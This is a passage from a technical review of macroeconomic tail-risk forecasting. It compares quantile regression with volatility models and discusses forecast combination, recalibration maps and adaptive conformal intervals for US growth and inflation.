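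A quarter later the quantile regression's forecasts crossed by more than 15 points, with a 5% quantile of 13.5 and a 95% quantile of −2.1. This happened because each regression multiplies the latest growth rate by its own slope, and the slopes were unstable. At the 95% level, the slope on lagged growth went from 0.45 to −0.44 after two more quarters of data. In the volatility model, the swings raised the estimated variance and produced a forecast range of −20 to 23, which is uninformative but coherent.

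### Whether anything beyond the mean is predictable

The volatility explanation still requires a predictable variance, and Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues (2020) doubt even that in *When is Growth at Risk?*. They summarised a large set of monthly US series in a global factor, which all the series share, and a financial factor, which captures what the financial series share beyond it. They then used these factors as predictors in the growth-at-risk procedure, forecasting from the mid-1980s to 2019.

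Adding the financial factor made almost no difference to the density scores one quarter ahead and improved them very slightly four quarters ahead. None of the models predicted the downturn of early 2008. In the model with the global factor, the forecast variance rose only a few quarters into the recession, and its level was unremarkable by the standards of the 1990s.

Their second exercise measured how precisely the changing shape of the distribution can be estimated. They fitted a skewed t-distribution to US growth from 1975 to 2019 and let its location, scale and asymmetry depend on past growth and the two factors. They estimated the mean fairly precisely, but the 90% bands around the standard deviation, skewness and tail fatness were wide. The estimated probability of negative growth varied a great deal over time, almost entirely because the mean did. The expected shortfall changed little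 over time once they subtracted the mean from it.

Of 43 individual predictors, only the spread between top-rated corporate bonds and Treasury bonds showed strong signs of predicting volatility. A rise of one standard deviation in the spread was associated with volatility 10% to 30% higher, although the estimates were also consistent with an effect close to zero. Repeating the search for 13 countries produced no stable set of predictors.

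A wide band shows that about 180 quarters are too few to measure how the variance depends on these predictors, not that the variance is constant. The scale in their model also depends only on observed indicators, whereas in GARCH and stochastic volatility models, volatility depends on its own past values. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against financial indicators as predictors of tail risk than against volatility models.

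### Replies from the other side

Nellie Liang, a discussant of the paper at Brookings, objected to the way Plagborg-Møller and colleagues built the financial factor. The global factor already contains financial series, so information that financial variables share with the rest of the economy is not attributed to them. Liang instead used two Chicago Fed indices, one of real activity and one of financial conditions, in quantile regressions on data from 1975. Tighter financial conditions lowered the 5% quantile of next-quarter growth significantly more than the median. This result held after Liang removed from each index the variation that the other could explain.

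These are full-sample estimates that rest on the few quarters in which conditions were very tight. Lucrezia Reichlin replied that the choice of data could not be the full explanation, because an earlier paper had used the same data as Adrian and colleagues and had found similarly little out-of-sample value in financial variables. In that paper, Reichlin, Ricco and Hasenzagl's *Financial Variables as Predictors of Real Growth Vulnerability*, credit spreads gave little advance notice of trouble. The one exception was the leverage of households and firms, which was a leading signal for the lower quantile.

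Mark Gertler, the other discussant, argued that even a real warning sign can be nearly useless to a forecaster. In cross-country data, a financial crisis followed 4.9% of credit booms and 2.8% of other periods. Booms raise the risk, but about 95% of them end without a crisis.

Other work supports modeling skewness. In *Modeling and Forecasting Macroeconomic Downside Risk*, Delle Monache, De Polis and Petrella let the skewness of the distribution change over time and found it negative before and during recessions and positive in expansions. Their out-of-sample forecasts were competitive. Clark, Huber and colleagues, in *Tail Forecasting with Multivariate Bayesian Additive Regression Trees*, report that nonlinear tree models improved forecasts of US data both overall and in the tails. In simulations by Carriero and colleagues with strongly skewed data, the common-factor model forecast tail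 risk best, and even the symmetric model did at least as well as quantile regression. Skewness in growth would therefore not by itself be a reason to prefer quantile regression.

Adding more countries is the obvious remedy for having too few recessions in the data. The multi-country quantile model of Clark and colleagues does this, and it already uses a feature from the volatility literature, a common factor whose variance changes over time. The 18-country test of FDRQS covers the pandemic, but the component models included neither a GARCH model nor a vector autoregression with stochastic volatility, so the good result does not establish that combining quantile models beats a simple volatility model.

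### Which models belong in the average

How much averaging can gain depends on how far apart the forecasts are. The quantile loss is a straight line on either side of the outcome, so when two quantile forecasts have equal weights and growth lands above or below both, the loss of the average forecast equals the average of the two losses. The average forecast does better than that only when growth lands between the two forecasts, and the gain is then half the distance from the outcome to the nearer forecast, at any τ.

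If growth is normal with standard deviation s and the forecasts lie fairly close to the true quantile, a gap of D between them yields an expected gain of roughly

D²/(8s²)

as a share of the lowest attainable loss. Two quantile regressions that differ by a tenth of a standard deviation gain about 0.1%. At half a standard deviation the gain is about 3%. Ten regressions on overlapping financial indicators will usually resemble the first case, and time-varying weights cannot help much either.

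A volatility model's forecasts are more likely to differ from those of the quantile regressions, since it estimates the tail from the variance of all past errors. In the oil-price combinations, for example, adding a quantile model improved a volatility model's forecast even though the quantile model had a much larger loss. For US growth the evidence is only indirect, because Carriero and colleagues compared the two types without averaging them. The case for combining them would be stronger if their losses were similar but their forecasts differed. In the upper tail, where the volatility models were clearly better, including them matters more than the choice of weights.

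The benefits of model diversity are limited. In the second quarter of 2020, the two models' 5% quantiles were 0.1 points apart and both more than 30 points too high, so any weights between zero and one that add up to one would have left the combined quantile more than 30 points too high. The gain above is relative to the average loss of the two models, so a sufficiently bad model still makes the combination worse than the better model alone.

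Combining volatility models with quantile regressions creates a problem for Bayesian weights. A volatility model has a full forecast density, while a quantile regression has only an asymmetric Laplace density used as a working likelihood. Suppose growth is standard normal and both models forecast the 5% quantile perfectly. The average log score is −1.42 for the correct normal density and −1.78 for the best-fitting asymmetric Laplace density. After twenty quarters without forgetting, the expected log odds correspond to more than 1,000 to 1 in favour of the volatility model, although the two quantile forecasts are identical. Weights based on past quantile losses avoid this problem.

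It takes many quarters of those losses to tell which model is better. In 140 quarters before the pandemic, a 13.5% difference in loss at the 5% quantile was not statistically significant, so a weighting scheme with an effective memory of 20 quarters would mostly follow noise. For the lower tail of growth, a reasonable starting point is to combine a few different kinds of models, using weights that start equal and change slowly. The set could include a quantile regression on financial conditions, an autoregression with GARCH errors and a vector autoregression with stochastic volatility.

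## Recalibrating a combined forecast

A combined distribution can be too wide, too narrow or off-centre whatever weights the forecaster chooses. A linear pool of calibrated models, for example, is too wide. Recalibration corrects the combined distribution using the pattern in its past probability integral transforms (PITs), without changing the weights.

Suppose outcomes fall below the combined forecast's 10% quantile 20% of the time. That quantile is really a 20% quantile, and the true 10% quantile is somewhere lower. To correct this, the forecaster picks an increasing function R, with R(0) = 0 and R(1) = 1, and replaces the combined probability F(y) by

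R(F(y)).

Here R(0.10) = 0.20, meaning that 20% of the PITs are at or below 0.10. The recalibrated quantile at level τ is the original quantile at level u, where R(u) = τ. If the PITs below 0.10 are evenly spread, R(u) = 2u in that range, and the new 10% quantile is the old 5% quantile. For a growth forecast that is normal with mean 2% and standard deviation 2%, recalibration lowers the published 10% quantile from −0.6% to −1.3%.

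Since R is increasing, recalibration cannot make quantiles cross. It requires a whole distribution, so a forecaster who has averaged only a few quantiles must first interpolate between them.

### A fixed beta map

The standard fixed map comes from the work on combining distributions that Gneiting and Ranjan published in 2013. They take R to be the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

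u^(a−1) (1 − u)^(b−1).

When a = b = 1, the forecast is unchanged. Equal values above one narrow it, equal values below one widen it, and unequal values also shift it to one side. Gneiting and Ranjan choose a, b and the model weights together by maximising the log score on past data.

Gneiting and Ranjan tested the map on two-day-ahead forecasts of the daily maximum temperature at Seattle-Tacoma airport. From 500 days of data they estimated a = b = 1.47, which turns the pool's 10% quantile into the 5.4% quantile of the recalibrated forecast. The recalibrated 10% quantile is the pool's 15% quantile. Over the following 559 test days the average log score rose from −2.010 to −1.960. For daily returns on the S&P 500 the estimates were close to one (1.10 and 1.08), and the score rose only from 3.469 to 3.470. Gneiting and Ranjan warn that the plain linear pool may be the better choice when data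 are scarce.

Two parameters cannot correct every error. For instance, no beta distribution can match PITs with several peaks. *Bayesian Nonparametric Calibration and Combination of Predictive Distributions* (Bassetti, Casarin and Ravazzolo, 2015) instead uses a mixture of beta distributions, which is more flexible but has more parameters to estimate.

### The most that recalibration can gain

Recalibration multiplies the forecast density at the outcome by r(u), the slope of R at the outcome's PIT, so the log score changes by log r(u). Let π(u) be the true density of the PIT. The expected gain is then

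∫ π log r = ∫ π log π − ∫ π log(π/r).

The last integral is never negative, and it is zero only if r = π, so the expected gain cannot exceed ∫ π log π, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the PIT distribution from uniformity. Wu and Griffin derive this bound, and it implies that the expected gain from any map is small when the forecast is already nearly calibrated.

Even serious tail errors can leave little to gain. Suppose 20% of outcomes fall below the 10% quantile and the PITs are otherwise evenly spread on each side of it. The bound is

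0.2 log 2 + 0.8 log(0.8/0.9) = 0.044,

so a perfect correction raises the density at the outcome by about 4.5% on average. Applying the same correction to a forecast that was already calibrated would lower the expected log score by 0.037.

The forecaster also has to estimate the map. In large samples, each free parameter fitted to T past PITs lowers the expected log score by about 1/(2T). With 80 quarters, estimating the two parameters of a beta map lowers the expected score by about 0.013, which still leaves most of the possible gain of 0.044. Estimating a map with eleven free parameters would reduce it by about 0.07, more than the possible gain.

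### Maps that change over time

A fixed map corrects the average error over the past, but the error may change as the weights or the economy change. Wu and Griffin therefore propose maps that adapt over time, using either the beta map or a spline. The spline divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins and fits a smooth increasing curve through them, so it can correct PIT distributions with several peaks.

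After each outcome, the forecaster moves the map's parameters in the direction that would have raised the latest log score most. Suppose a beta map starts at a = b = 1 and the next PIT is 0.05, a low outcome. The slope of the log score is 1 + log 0.05 = −2.0 in a and 1 + log 0.95 = 0.95 in b, so a falls, say to 0.90, and b rises, say to 1.05. The recalibrated forecast then puts 13% probability below the pool's 10% quantile, so the published 10% quantile moves down.

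Because the right speed of adjustment isn't known in advance, Wu and Griffin run five versions, ranging from one that never adjusts to one that adjusts rapidly, and combine them by dynamic model averaging with a forgetting factor of 0.95.

The gradient updates can respond to a change only after it has affected the outcomes. Wu and Griffin's second method adds a small neural network that uses eight features of the current forecast, including its width, skewness and tail lengths, to make a first correction before the outcome is known. This can help when the component models suddenly disagree and the pooled forecast widens. The gradient updates then correct the remaining error.

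In simulations of about 2,000 periods, the gradient updates alone scored worse than a fixed map in six of seven designs. The exception was a pool that switched between two opposite calibration errors. The errors nearly cancelled over the whole sample, so the fixed map learned little, and the gradient updates beat it by 0.07 to 0.09 per period. When the forecasters began to disagree, the network raised the log score by about 0.2 in the first period, while the other methods gained almost nothing for at least 30 periods.

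Thirty quarters is more than seven years, so the network's speed would be valuable in macroeconomics. But 2,000 quarters is 500 years, and the network had many regime changes to learn from, while an inflation forecaster has only a few.

### US inflation from 1961 to 2014

Wu and Griffin applied the maps to one-quarter-ahead forecasts of US inflation, using four small models like those of McAlinn and West. They pooled the models with the loss discounting framework, using twelve settings for how fast the second layer discounts the past.

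The raw pool tended to overpredict inflation. At all twelve settings, it failed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov, Anderson–Darling and chi-squared tests of uniformity, while all six recalibrated versions passed them. Because the twelve settings share the same models and outcomes, they provide much less evidence than twelve independent tests would. Every forecast, recalibrated or not, failed the Ljung–Box test for autocorrelation.

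The map is designed to make PITs uniform, so it should at least pass a uniformity test. The scores are a harder test. The table shows the gains in score over the raw pool at a discount setting of 0.9, where positive numbers mean improvement.

| Map | Log score | 90% interval score | 95% interval score | Lower-tail score | Upper-tail score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta, fixed | 0.032 | 0.014 | 0.058 | 0.044 | −0.018 |
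| Beta, gradient updates | 0.026 | 0.056 | 0.125 | 0.026 | −0.004 |
| Beta, with network | 0.029 | 0.058 | 0.091 | 0.023 | 0.002 |
| Spline, fixed | −0.045 | 0.018 | 0.081 | −0.014 | −0.023 |
| Spline, gradient updates | 0.013 | 0.027 | 0.036 | 0.012 | −0.001 |
| Spline, with network | 0.012 | 0.033 | 0.036 | 0.016 | −0.005 |

None of the changes in the log score is statistically significant. The fixed beta map did best, with a gain of 0.032, which suggests that the pool's error was mostly a constant shift. The fixed spline lost 0.045. Eleven of its 13 parameters are free and must be estimated from at most 150 past PITs, so by the approximation above, estimation error worsens the score by 0.04 or more.

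The interval scores improved more clearly. The 95% interval score is the width of the interval plus 40 times the distance by which an outcome misses it. The score equals 40 times the sum of the quantile losses at the 2.5% and 97.5% levels. The raw pool's score was 1.456, so the best gain of 0.125 cut the sum of the two tail losses by about 9%. All four adaptive maps improved both interval scores, with significance levels between 1% and 10%.

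These gains probably depend on few events, since a correct 95% interval would miss only seven or eight outcomes in 150 quarters. They also seem limited to the lower tail, which is disappointing for a central bank worried about high inflation. Five of the six maps improved the censored likelihood score for the lower tail, but only one improved the score for the upper tail, and by just 0.002 (last two columns).

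### Little left to correct in predictive synthesis

Predictive synthesis already adjusts for the models' biases through its drifting intercept and weights, so there may be less for recalibration to correct. Wu and Griffin compared predictive synthesis with the loss discounting pool over 100 quarters. Before recalibration, its average log score was 0.064, against −0.030 for the pool, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did not reject the calibration of either.

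Recalibration mostly made the synthesis worse. Only the spline with a network raised the synthesis's log score, by a statistically insignificant 0.015. The fixed beta map lowered it by 0.072 and the fixed spline by 0.107, both significant at the 5% level, and all six maps worsened the CRPS. On the same 100 quarters, the fixed beta map also lowered the pool's log score by 0.068, although it had been the best map for the pool over the longer sample.

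However, synthesis is not always well calibrated. For monthly exchange rates, its 90% intervals contained up to 96% of outcomes. Adaptive beta maps raised the log score by up to about 0.05 for the euro, the Swiss franc and the yen. It makes sense to test the combined forecast first and recalibrate it only if its PITs are clearly uneven.

### Steering coverage directly

Conformal prediction builds an interval from past forecast errors. If 90% of past errors were smaller than 1.2 points, the 90% interval is the forecast plus or minus 1.2. *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging* (2025) applies this method to averages of models. The usual guarantee of correct coverage requires exchangeable data, meaning that the order of the observations carries no information. Inflation data do not meet this requirement.

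Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop this requirement by adjusting the interval's nominal level after every outcome. The same rule works for a single quantile. The forecaster aims for a breach rate of τ but publishes the quantile at a working level p, updated by

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + γ(τ − Bₜ),

where Bₜ is one after a breach and zero otherwise, and γ is the step size. With τ = 0.10 and γ = 0.05, a breach lowers the working level from 0.10 to 0.055, and each quarter without a breach raises it by 0.005. It takes nine quiet quarters to undo one breach, the same ratio as in the quantile loss.

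The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. If p falls below zero, the forecaster publishes minus infinity, which no outcome can breach, so p starts rising again. The reverse happens above one. The working level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and the gap between the breach rate and τ over T quarters can be at most

(max(p₁, 1 − p₁) + γ)/(Tγ).

This holds for any data. The bound shrinks to zero as T grows, but it gives very little information with 80 quarters. The table uses τ = 0.10 and a starting level of 0.10.

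| Step size γ | Working level after one breach | Largest possible gap over 80 quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.096 | 226 percentage points |
| 0.05 | 0.055 | 24 percentage points |
| 0.10 | 0.010 | 12.5 percentage points |

Gibbs and Candès used a step size of γ = 0.005 in their experiments, which included daily stock-market data. Over 80 quarters, the theorem then guarantees only that the breach rate will be within 226 percentage points of its target, which is always true. Even at γ = 0.10, the guarantee allows 18 breaches where 8 are expected, enough for Kupiec's test to easily reject correct coverage. At γ = 0.05, guaranteeing a breach rate within two percentage points of the target would take 950 quarters, or almost 240 years. Experience shows that actual coverage is usually much closer to the target than these worst cases, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

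A larger step size makes the bound tighter but the forecasts more erratic. At γ = 0.10, a single breach moves the published 10% quantile to the combined forecast's 1% quantile. Ochoa Rivera and Tewari (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction*, point out that good average coverage can hide swings between overly cautious and overly bold forecasts. To address the choice of step size, Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, run several at once and weight them by their past quantile losses.

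Updating each level separately can also cause quantile crossing, which never happens with a recalibration map. If γ = 0.10 and an outcome falls between the 5% and 10% quantiles, the working level for the 10% quantile drops to 0.01 while the one for the 5% quantile rises to 0.055, so the two forecasts are in the wrong order. Ochoa Rivera and Tewari prevent this by updating all levels together under an ordering constraint.

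Oancea (2026), in *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals*, tested conformal intervals on 48 economic and financial series, 28 of them monthly inflation rates in Europe. With a 90% target, adaptive conformal inference covered 88.4% of outcomes on average and 79.5% for the worst series. Intervals from a fixed set of past errors covered only 78.1% on average. The comparison somewhat favors the adaptive method because Oancea estimated the forecasting model once and never updated it, so the fixed intervals were likely to miss too many outcomes when the economy changed. In Germany and Romania, a version that adjusts only the nominal level reacted late to the inflation surge of 2021 to 2023, and its coverage fell during the surge.

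Interval coverage also doesn't measure which side the misses fall on. A 90% interval for inflation can meet its target even if every miss is on the high side. The true chance of inflation exceeding the upper end is then 10% rather than 5%. A central bank that cares about one tail should therefore adjust that quantile separately.
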